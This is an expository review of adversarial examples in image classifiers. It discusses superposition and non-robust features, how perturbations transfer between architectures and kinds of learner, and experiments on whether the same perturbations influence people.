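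Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested, which partly confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave an attacker fewer active units to work through. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the data the same. New networks trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs ended up with fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

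*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi used the same kind of network but made 30 of the 100 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2). The weak features represented the non-robust features of the 2019 theory. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at two of the levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

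This would connect the two theories, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees the result. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 for the sparsest data and more for the rest. Even the smallest budget was roughly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. Dropping weak features also added little to the network's reconstruction error, because their values are small. In classification, however, a small measurement can be the best evidence available, as feature B was in the earlier two-measurement example. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy setting only approximates the original definitions.

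### Looking for superposition in real networks

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. It computes a strength zᵢ for each direction dᵢ in the dictionary and adds up the results:

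activations ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero.

Training lowers the reconstruction error and keeps the solution sparse, either by penalising the sum of the strengths or by keeping only the k largest. If a layer holds many sparse features in superposition, the dictionary learned from it should contain something close to them.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with increasing L2 budgets. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct from a few directions.

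The evidence is indirect because reconstruction error does not measure overlap. Adversarial training also makes a network ignore much of the fine detail in an image, and activations with less detail may be easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap. Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no other change that would lower the error, but Shi and colleagues consider the possible confounds untested. Gorton and Lewis also could not test the reverse, whether changing superposition would make a ResNet18 more robust, because they had no way to change it while leaving the rest of the network alone.

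They also counted how many dictionary directions each image activates. In the network's last stage, an ordinary image activated 126 on average and a PGD adversarial example 351. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly, but it might also happen because the autoencoder fits unusual images badly and uses more directions to describe them. The fast gradient sign method hardly raised the count (128).

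Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They estimated an "effective" number from how evenly a layer's total activity is divided among the directions in the dictionary. Four equally active directions count as four. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. (The formula is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares.)

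When networks had only two categories to distinguish, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten categories, it could reduce the number by as much as 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping some if they don't.

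That contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It could still fit the ImageNet result, since telling 1,000 categories apart leaves a ResNet18 much less spare capacity than telling ten apart. But it doesn't show that interference is harmless, because Bereska and colleagues report feature counts for robust networks relative to ordinary ones, and features are forced to overlap only when they outnumber the neurons.

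### Predicting an attack from the geometry

If attacks exploit interference, the feature directions should determine which perturbation works best. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a toy classifier. Each category has its own block of input numbers, and the correct answer is the category whose numbers have the largest sum. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

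The network compresses the input x into a few dimensions, h = Wₑx, and scores each category c as w_c · h, where w_c is that category's direction. Take an attack from a source category s to a target category t, with an L2 budget ε. The perturbation that raises the target's score most, relative to the source's, is

δ = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

A perturbation δ moves h by Wₑδ, so the difference between the two scores changes by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ, which equals g · δ. For a δ of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g.

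In the trained networks, the first layer stored evidence for a category along nearly the same direction that the second layer used to read it. The best attack therefore changes the input for any category c roughly in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), the dot product of that category's direction with the difference between the target and source directions.

Suppose a network represents three categories in two dimensions, with one input each and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The path for an attack from category 1 to category 2 is (−1, 1). The three inputs should change in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41, so the largest change lowers the evidence for category 3, even though it is neither the source nor the target. If category 3 instead had the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the path would be zero and the attack would not change its input. The attack therefore depends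 on how the categories' directions are arranged, even when the numbers of categories and dimensions stay the same.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the predicted perturbations with those that PGD found. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 categories in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

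Such close agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. g and PGD would agree in a linear classifier even without superposition, and Shi and colleagues note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

The control experiments are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it learned category directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two categories to 11.1% for eight, although more categories also make the task harder. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one category's direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other categories then left that category's inputs unchanged.

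The geometry also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together does not change how much they overlap, so it does not change the best perturbations either. Two networks that arrange their features in the same way, up to a rotation, should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how constrained the arrangement was by making some input features tend to occur together. A network performs better when features that occur together interfere little with each other, so these correlations limit how it can arrange them.

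When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the categories in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. At least in this model, attacks can transfer because of correlations in the data, even though they work through interference.

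### Tests on image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the category scores. For each attack, they computed a predicted profile, which lists how much each category's direction overlaps with the path from source to target. They compared it with a measured profile, which uses the gradients of the scores to estimate how much the pixel perturbation raises or lowers each category's score. They left out the source and target categories because including them would make the agreement look better than it is.

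In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as expected from the overlaps. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 2/255. The last column is accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

| Dimensions before the scores | Mean overlap of category directions | Correlation of the two profiles | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, damaged images |
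|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation is high when the categories overlap strongly, and the same trend appeared in ResNet-50 and in three other image collections. It also appeared in ViTs designed without a narrow layer, since training can squeeze the last layer too. In those networks, strong weight decay, a common training rule that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

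But both profiles depend on the same category directions, so their agreement mostly shows that a successful attack moves the last representation roughly from the source towards the target. It doesn't explain why a change of two brightness levels per pixel can move the representation so far.

The accuracy figures also pose a problem for the superposition account. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on damaged images rises and falls with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays low throughout, and conclude that the fragility is not just a lack of capacity. But although the mean overlap fell to a fifth of its highest value, accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Something other than overlap in the last layer must therefore be enough to make the widest networks fragile. It could be interference in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure,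 or non-robust features in the images. Accuracies this low may also hide differences that a smaller perturbation budget would reveal.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. The earlier example with measurements A and B shows that it isn't necessary, because a small perturbation reversed B even though the two features occupied separate dimensions and did not interfere. Stevinson and colleagues expect that superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity and be secondary elsewhere.

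### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

The two theories have different consequences for interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their answers. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. If a network recognises cats partly by a fragile pattern in the grain of the image, a faithful explanation has to include that pattern, even though it means nothing to us. An explanation that mentions only whiskers is easy to understand but leaves out part of the evidence the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues therefore warn against methods that make explanations tidier by building in assumptions about how they should look. They think the remedy has to come from changing how networks are trained.

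On the superposition account, every feature might be something people understand, such as a wheel, a brick wall or wet grass. An attack raises the readout for "cat" because a hundred of these features each contribute 0.005. An explanation that listed all hundred would be tedious but faithful, and each item would make sense. Only the overlaps, such as the one between "brick wall" and "cat", might reflect nothing more than a lack of space in the layer. Gorton and Lewis conclude that interpretability and robustness research have closely related aims, because less superposition would help both. However, the network would then be able to hold fewer features.

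Readable features would not be enough to make a whole network readable, because superposition also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these effects "interference weights" and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining the whole network. If a connection from "brick wall" to "cat" exists only because the two features' directions overlap, someone reading the network's connections has to find out that it serves no purpose.

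There is little evidence yet on whether understandable features can account for real attacks. In an exploratory experiment, Stevinson and colleagues attacked CLIP, reducing its accuracy to zero on the images used, then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Accuracy recovered to only 1% or 2% for three of the four layers tested, and to 11% for the other. The autoencoder's directions therefore retain most of what makes the attack work. The experiment did not test whether people could understand those directions.

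Adversarially trained networks are often easier to interpret, but this also does not help decide between the two theories, because both predict it. Adversarial training may remove features that people cannot interpret, or it may reduce interference between the features that people can interpret. Bereska and colleagues add that if robust networks sometimes have more features, the improvement cannot come simply from having fewer.

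### Does superposition make adversarial examples faults again?

If a perturbation raises the readout for "cat" only by activating bricks and grass, it contains no evidence of a cat. The network's mistake would then be a flaw, though one that comes with a useful way of saving space. In a 2023 debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a post argued that adversarial examples are mostly features and that the early toy-model results were little evidence against this. Those results showed only a correlation, and a network that stores more features also gives an attacker more features to manipulate. The post also cited a finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones. Its author expected narrow layers to be more fragile because they would pack features more densely.

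A commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if they had the same total number of neurons and learned the same features. The post's author answered that a narrow layer still has to carry more information per neuron. The commenter also thought superposition explains how adversarial examples could be very common and still be faults.

The later experiments by Gorton and Lewis go beyond correlation, at least in toy models. The other objection still applies, because a network trained on sparser data stores more features and also packs them more tightly.

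The formal definitions do not resolve this either, because a readout that mixes real evidence for "cat" with interference also counts as a useful non-robust feature.

The fixed-shift experiment is more informative. A network trained on bricks and grass labelled "cat" should learn a rule that fails on real cats. Gorton and Lewis answer that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful components, but they did not test this. It could be true if the overlaps follow the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that separately trained ViTs developed similar overlaps, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar categories. A perturbation that works through such overlaps would carry some real information about which categories resemble each other, so calling it simply a fault would be misleading.

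To test whether interference is the main cause, one could spread the same features over more dimensions in a real network, without changing its accuracy, and measure how large a perturbation is needed to fool the network. The perturbation should have to be larger than before if interference is the main cause, but about the same size if the features themselves are fragile.

It would also help to split real perturbations into the part that acts directly on the target's features and the part that acts through interference, and then build a fixed-shift training set from each. If a new network trained on the interference set learned nothing about ordinary images, the interference part would belong with Nakkiran's perturbations. Both experiments require a reliable list of the feature directions in the hidden layers. Sparse autoencoders do not yet provide one, because different training runs can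 give different feature counts for the same network, as Bereska and colleagues point out.

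## Do different vision architectures rely on the same patterns?

If fragile patterns belong to the photographs and not to one network, other networks trained on similar photographs should find them too, whatever their architecture. The evidence on this is easy to misread, because researchers use the word "universal" for several different findings:

- One perturbation fools a network on many images.
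- One perturbation fools many networks.
- The features that perturbations change are useful to many kinds of learner, including learners that never see a label.

None of these implies another. A pattern could fool one network on nearly every photograph and have no effect on another. A perturbation could fool a dozen networks trained on labelled photographs but be useless to one trained without labels. The networks compared here had ordinary training, because adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses.

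### One perturbation for many images

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network when added to a large share of all images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, made targeted ones by solving

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average over K images x of L(f(x + δ), t),

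where t is the target label. With K = 1 this is an ordinary targeted attack. They used PGD in both cases, so the only difference is how many images the same δ has to work on. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad categories, and the L2 budget was 6.

Universal perturbations look far more meaningful than ordinary ones. When amplified, they show shapes that resemble cat heads, birds or the outlines of trucks, and the patches that people recognise best are also the ones that most often fool the network on their own. Universal perturbations still work on a fair number of images after being shifted, whereas an ordinary perturbation shifted by more than eight pixels reaches its target only 10% of the time, which is no better than chance.

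Universal perturbations contain much less evidence about the categories than ordinary perturbations do. Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment, in which a new network trains on images whose labels match only the perturbations. The network reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% after training on universal ones. Universal perturbations still contain some real information. In a fixed-shift version of the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, where faint visible cues point to the wrong answer, a network trained on them classified 19.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

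The information disappears quickly as K grows. Accuracy was 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images, 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256. Recognisable shapes become obvious only at around 64 images, when most of the useful signal has gone. Splitting the perturbation budget between two images does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the new network still reached 76.6% when Park and colleagues halved the budget of the ordinary perturbations. They suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different images.

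Universal perturbations work on many images, but they also transfer less well to other networks than ordinary perturbations do. Park and colleagues made both kinds using one ResNet-18 and tested them on another ResNet-18 and on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. For every target category, the ordinary perturbations produced the target answer more often.

### A test of why perturbations transfer

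Ilyas and colleagues explain the transfer of adversarial examples between models by non-robust features that the models share. If they are right, an architecture that easily learns the features in a ResNet-50's perturbations should also learn to use those features when it trains on ordinary photographs, and the same perturbations should fool it.

They tested the prediction on five architectures.

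1. Train each architecture on the fixed-shift set made with a ResNet-50, and measure its accuracy on ordinary test images.
2. Train the same architectures on the original photographs.
3. Measure how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fool the networks from step 2.

The architectures that scored higher in step 1 were also fooled more often in step 3. This correlation is better evidence of shared features than a transfer rate alone, because a fault that two networks happen to share could help an attack succeed in step 3 but could not help a network recognise a ship in step 1.

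However, the experiment compared only five architectures, and they differ in more than the features they prefer. An architecture that closely resembles a ResNet-50 may learn its features easily and also share its faults, and those shared faults could cause some of the transfer. The experiment also predates the vision transformer, which appeared in 2020, so it could not test whether such a different design would fit the same trend.

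### Transfer within and between families

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared ViTs, ResNets and "Big Transfer" models (BiTs). BiTs are convolutional like ResNets, but they are first trained on a much larger collection of photographs, as ViTs are. The two strongest attacks in the study reduced every network's accuracy to zero when the attacker had access to its weights.

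For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, made perturbations for one network and tested the perturbed images on the other. They tried the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and a variant of PGD that carries part of each step over into the next, and kept the best result. The L∞ limit was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 (about 8/255) and 0.062 for ImageNet (about 16/255). Any wrong answer counted as a success. The table averages their results over all pairs of different networks, leaving out a hybrid of the two designs.

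| Perturbations made for | Tested on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Another ViT | 73% | 59% |
| BiT | Another BiT | 64% | 26% |
| ResNet | Another ResNet | 85% | 88% |
| ViT | BiT | 50% | 33% |
| ViT | ResNet | 16% | 37% |
| BiT | ViT | 11% | 10% |
| BiT | ResNet | 8% | 18% |
| ResNet | ViT | 7% | 24% |
| ResNet | BiT | 17% | 40% |

Adversarial perturbations made for one model usually fool models of the same family more often than models of other families, but the main divide is not between convolutional networks and transformers. BiTs and ResNets are both convolutional, yet on CIFAR-10 a BiT's perturbations fooled ResNets only 8% of the time, half as often as those of a ViT, which is a transformer. On ImageNet, ViT perturbations fooled ResNets more often than one BiT's perturbations fooled the other BiT.

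Image size also affects how often perturbations transfer, even between networks with the same architecture. At the same image size, perturbations transferred between a 12-layer and a 24-layer ViT about 90% of the time. Between two 24-layer ViTs, one taking images 224 pixels wide and the other 512, the rates were 64.5% from the smaller size to the larger and 43.4% in the other direction. Resizing a perturbation alters its fine detail, which may be enough to weaken it.

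The transfer rates also differ by direction. On CIFAR-10, ViT perturbations fooled BiTs 50% of the time, but BiT perturbations fooled ViTs only 11% of the time. The two models share the same features whichever model the perturbation was made for, so the transfer rate must measure something besides sharing.

Two other studies found that perturbations transfer more easily from ViTs to convolutional networks than in the other direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 0.1. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found the same asymmetry with two attacks that use only a network's outputs, so it isn't only due to how gradients pass through a transformer. It also found that transfer within a model family falls as the models get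 larger.

### Two readings of the same low numbers

Papers draw opposite conclusions from the low transfer of adversarial examples between ViTs and convolutional networks. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) takes this as a sign that the two designs rely on different features, with convolutional networks emphasising local texture and ViTs capturing global relationships. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) concludes that the two are "not as different as one might suspect".

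The second conclusion comes from a better attack. An ordinary attack on a ViT follows the gradient through every part of the network, including the attention units, which decide how strongly each patch influences the others. The resulting perturbation fits the details of that one network too closely. The improved attack leaves out the gradients of the attention units and changes only some of the patches at each step. In tests with eight ViTs, four ordinary convolutional networks and three robust ones, it greatly increased transfer, including transfer to convolutional networks. Only the method of finding perturbations had changed, so the low transfer rates of ordinary attacks partly reflect the attacks themselves and aren't enough to determine how different the networks' features are.

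Shao and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the designs are sensitive to different things. They made PGD perturbations for each network, kept only the coarse or the fine part, and added that part to the image. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for perturbations with a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels.

| Network | Unaltered images | Coarse part added | Fine part added |
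|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ViT-B/16 that receives ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT that first merges neighbouring patches | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% |

The coarse part lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50 by about the same amount, 20 and 19 percentage points. The fine part lowered the ViT's accuracy by 42 points and the ResNet's by 74. This agrees with later frequency measurements by Chen and colleagues, in which coarse content accounted for more of the damage in ViTs than in convolutional networks. The difference is one of degree, since the fine part was still more damaging than the coarse part for ViT-B/16.

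The networks in the last two rows are both transformers, but each has an added stage at the start that combines neighbouring pixels or patches, and both are about as sensitive to fine detail as the convolutional networks. The difference in sensitivity may therefore come more from the opening layers than from attention. However, the makers of these published networks trained them in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

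Shao and colleagues use this to explain the lopsided transfer. They assume that fine patterns are often peculiar to one model, so a perturbation that relies less on them should transfer better. A simpler explanation may be that a network that is easier to fool in general is also easier to fool with other networks' perturbations, whatever patterns it uses. At a budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, the ResNet-50 variant kept 28.2% accuracy under PGD, while ViT-B/16 kept 48.9%. It is also not settled that the ViT architecture itself is more resistant. According to Mondal and Jagtap, early comparisons often compared large, heavily pre-trained ViTs with smaller convolutional networks, and a later study that matched size and training found that convolutional networks could equal or beat ViTs under strong attacks.

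### How the choice of budget changes the answer

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), a study of fly vision, shows how much the result can depend on the way transfer is measured. Dhawan examined 50 models of the fruit fly's motion vision, wired according to the connectome, a map of the connections between the fly's neurons. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks of three sizes on the same task, estimating motion in film scenes, and tested transfer with two of each size. The test movies showed drifting stripes, and an attack succeeded if the model's estimate of their direction was wrong by more than 90 degrees.

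Dhawan scaled the perturbations in two ways. In the first, each perturbation was just large enough to fool the model it was made for. In the second, every perturbation had the same size limit, about a third of the stripes' contrast.

| Perturbations made for | Tested on | Just enough to fool the source | Same budget for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome model | Another connectome model | 14.8% | 61.2% |
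| Convolutional network | Another of the same size | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Connectome model | Convolutional network | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| Convolutional network | Connectome model | 10.7% | 24.9% |

If we scale perturbations to each source's own threshold, the connectome models look less alike than the convolutional networks (0.15 against 0.29). With one budget for all, they look more alike (0.61 against 0.50), and the rates between the two families go from nearly equal to clearly unequal. The ViT comparisons all used fixed budgets, so we don't know how much of their asymmetry would remain if perturbations were scaled to each source's threshold.

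The rule matters because transfer can depend on the strength of the perturbations even when two networks use exactly the same pattern. Suppose one network changes its answer when the pattern's strength reaches 1.0 and the other when it reaches 1.2. A perturbation just strong enough for the first network fails on the second, but one just strong enough for the second also fools the first, so transfer across the two directions is 50%. If every perturbation has a strength of 1.5, transfer is 100%. When a perturbation only just fools its source network, even a small difference between the networks can make it fail on the other.

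The larger budget may change what the movie shows. Random noise as large as a successful perturbation never reversed a model's answer in 660 attempts. Stripes moving the opposite way did reverse answers, typically at about twice the strength of the optimised perturbation. Dhawan thinks the optimised perturbations may also work by concentrating opposite motion where the model is most sensitive. Some of the transfer at the larger budget could therefore be a reasonable response to real motion in the movie.

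The comparison with convolutional networks of the same size also rests on only 24 outcomes, with 7 successes under one budget rule and 12 under the other. Dhawan treats these rates as descriptive. They can't establish which family is more uniform, and they come from motion estimation rather than classification, but they show that a ranking by transfer means little unless the budget rule is stated.

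### Why transfer and shared features can come apart

Perturbations can transfer even when two networks use different features. Mahmood and colleagues counted any wrong answer, so a perturbed image of a cat could count as a transfer if the ViT classified it as a frog and the ResNet classified it as a truck, perhaps because of different parts of the perturbation. A fault that two networks share would also make perturbations transfer, and networks with similarly arranged internal features can share faults.

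Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that picks either a ViT or a BiT at random for each image. They then attacked both networks jointly by adding the two networks' gradients at each step, after weighting the ViT's gradient by how much attention the ViT pays to each part of the image. On ImageNet the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. If the defence picks each network half the time, at least 83.6% of the perturbed images must fool both. Yet ordinary perturbations made for the ViT fooled the BiT only 26.3% of the time.

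The joint attack is nearly the reverse of Nakkiran's method, which used other networks' gradients to keep those networks' answers correct. With enough access, an attacker can often find a perturbation that fools one network alone, or one that fools two very different networks, within similar limits on its size. The transfer rate shows which kind an ordinary search tends to find. The joint attack doesn't prove that the ViT and the BiT share a feature, because a single perturbation can contain one pattern that affects the ViT and another that affects the BiT.

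Failed transfer is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example with measurements A and B, the adversarially trained classifier still used the fragile measurement B, but gave it so little weight that it answered correctly after the change that fooled the ordinary classifier. The change failed to transfer even though both classifiers used B.

A more informative test is whether a classifier can learn from one network's perturbations using another network's features. Park and colleagues tested this for universal perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They kept an existing network's representation fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using perturbed images with random target labels. On ordinary photographs, the classifier reached 36.9% accuracy with features from an ordinary ResNet-18, 35.0% with those from a ResNet-18 that had started from different random weights, and 26.4%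 with those from VGG-16. Robust features gave 22.3%, which indicates how much a classifier could learn from faint visible cues.

A second ResNet-18 could therefore use the patterns almost as well as the first. VGG-16 did little better than the robust features, so these two convolutional architectures shared the patterns only weakly, at least for universal perturbations. The same test with a ViT and a ResNet, ideally using ordinary perturbations and a fixed shift of labels, would show more about what they have in common than another table of transfer rates.

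### Learners that never see a label

ViTs and ResNets differ in design, but most of the ones compared above learned from labelled photographs. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. Their test includes three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of one picture), masked image modelling (filling in missing patches) and diffusion (removing noise).

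Their score for non-robust features on CIFAR-10, 0.307 of the accuracy that ordinary images give, should be compared with the score from guessing, which is above zero. If a method normally reaches 80% accuracy on ten categories, guessing would score 0.125, and 0.307 would mean an accuracy of about 25%.

The contrast with robust features is starker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. The non-robust features scored 0.645 for supervised learning, 0.141 for diffusion and 0.074 for contrastive learning, while the robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775.

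In these tests, a learner without labels could miss a fragile pattern because of the random picture underneath it. Another experiment by Li and colleagues partly avoids that problem. They extracted fragile patterns from the networks that had learned without labels, starting from random noise instead of a picture. They then trained new networks on the resulting images and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing is right 10% of the time.

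| Patterns taken from | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The most informative comparison is between the supervised learner's 18.7% and the contrastive learner's 60.0% on the contrastive network's patterns. Both learners were ResNet-18s, so architecture can't explain the gap. Training with labels also rewards a supervised learner for using patterns that predict them, yet this one learned far less from the patterns than the contrastive learner did. When the patterns lay on photographs instead of noise, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 22.2% against 41.8%.

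The rest of the table is less clear. The masked-image network's patterns helped a contrastive learner almost as much as a masked-image learner. The masked-image and diffusion learners also used other architectures, a small ViT and a U-Net (a convolutional design for producing images), so both architecture and method vary in those columns.

Transfer between ways of learning also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues measured how much attacks on the contrastive training objective also harm classification on CIFAR-10. An attack on the full objective lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original position, lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The choice of objective therefore accounts for some of the poor transfer but not all of it, because perturbations still transferred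 poorly between the four kinds of network when every attack used the classification loss.

These results support the claim that supervised networks share patterns partly because they share a task. A pattern can be real evidence about a category and still be of little use to a learner that reconstructs images. In the example with A and B, the fragile measurement B predicts the category far better than A, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the data. A classifier that ignored B would lose its best evidence, but a network that learns by filling in patches could ignore B and reconstruct the data almost as well.

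## Are people influenced by the same perturbations?

People differ from image classifiers in how they are built, what they have learned from and what they use vision for. If perturbations made for networks sway people in the same direction, then the patterns in those perturbations influence more than one family of similar learners. Naming what a picture shows is too easy a task to reveal a weak influence, so experimenters have shown pictures so briefly that people make mistakes, or asked questions that the picture's obvious content doesn't answer.

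### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so an attack on people has to rely on transfer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made each perturbation fool ten convolutional networks at once, since a perturbation that works on many networks is more likely to work on another. They also put a model of the retina in front of the networks. This model blurs each part of the image more the further it lies from the centre of gaze, as the eye does, so the attack gains nothing from detail that a person could not see.

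The 38 participants looked at a cross, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to say what the picture had shown. A session covered cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The L∞ budget was 32 brightness levels, four times the usual 8/255 and large enough for people to notice. There were four kinds of picture:

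- the original photograph
- the photograph perturbed towards the other category, such as a cat perturbed towards "dog"
- the photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed by up to 40 levels towards one of the two categories, so that both buttons were wrong

The upside-down perturbation controls for image quality. It has the same size and texture as the upright one, but its parts no longer line up with the picture. On two networks not used in the attack, it changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

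People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues present the same data again as their Experiment 1 and give a 95% interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rate. Because the data are the same, the two papers count as one experiment here.

The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that the perturbation biases people towards a particular category. Loss of image quality might make people miss a cat, but it would not make one aeroplane look more like a dog and another more like a cat. In all three pairings, people chose the targeted category more often than chance. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

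A perturbation of 32 levels can also hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The participants still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so hidden detail may explain some of the original effect. This also complicates a suggestion by Elsayed and colleagues that people resist such images when feedback connections in the brain have time to take effect.

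### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are patterns generated from scratch instead of by altering a photograph. A network classifies these patterns with high confidence as, for example, a bagel or an armadillo. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

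Eight experiments with 1,800 participants extended this to coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and solid objects with misleading textures. In one version, participants were not told about a machine and answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels. In every experiment, 81% to 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

Those percentages are shares of participants, so they give little information about how often each person agreed with the machine. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone's method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people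 guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. Where the reported figures were 88% and 90%, participants agreed with the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants agreed on as many as half.

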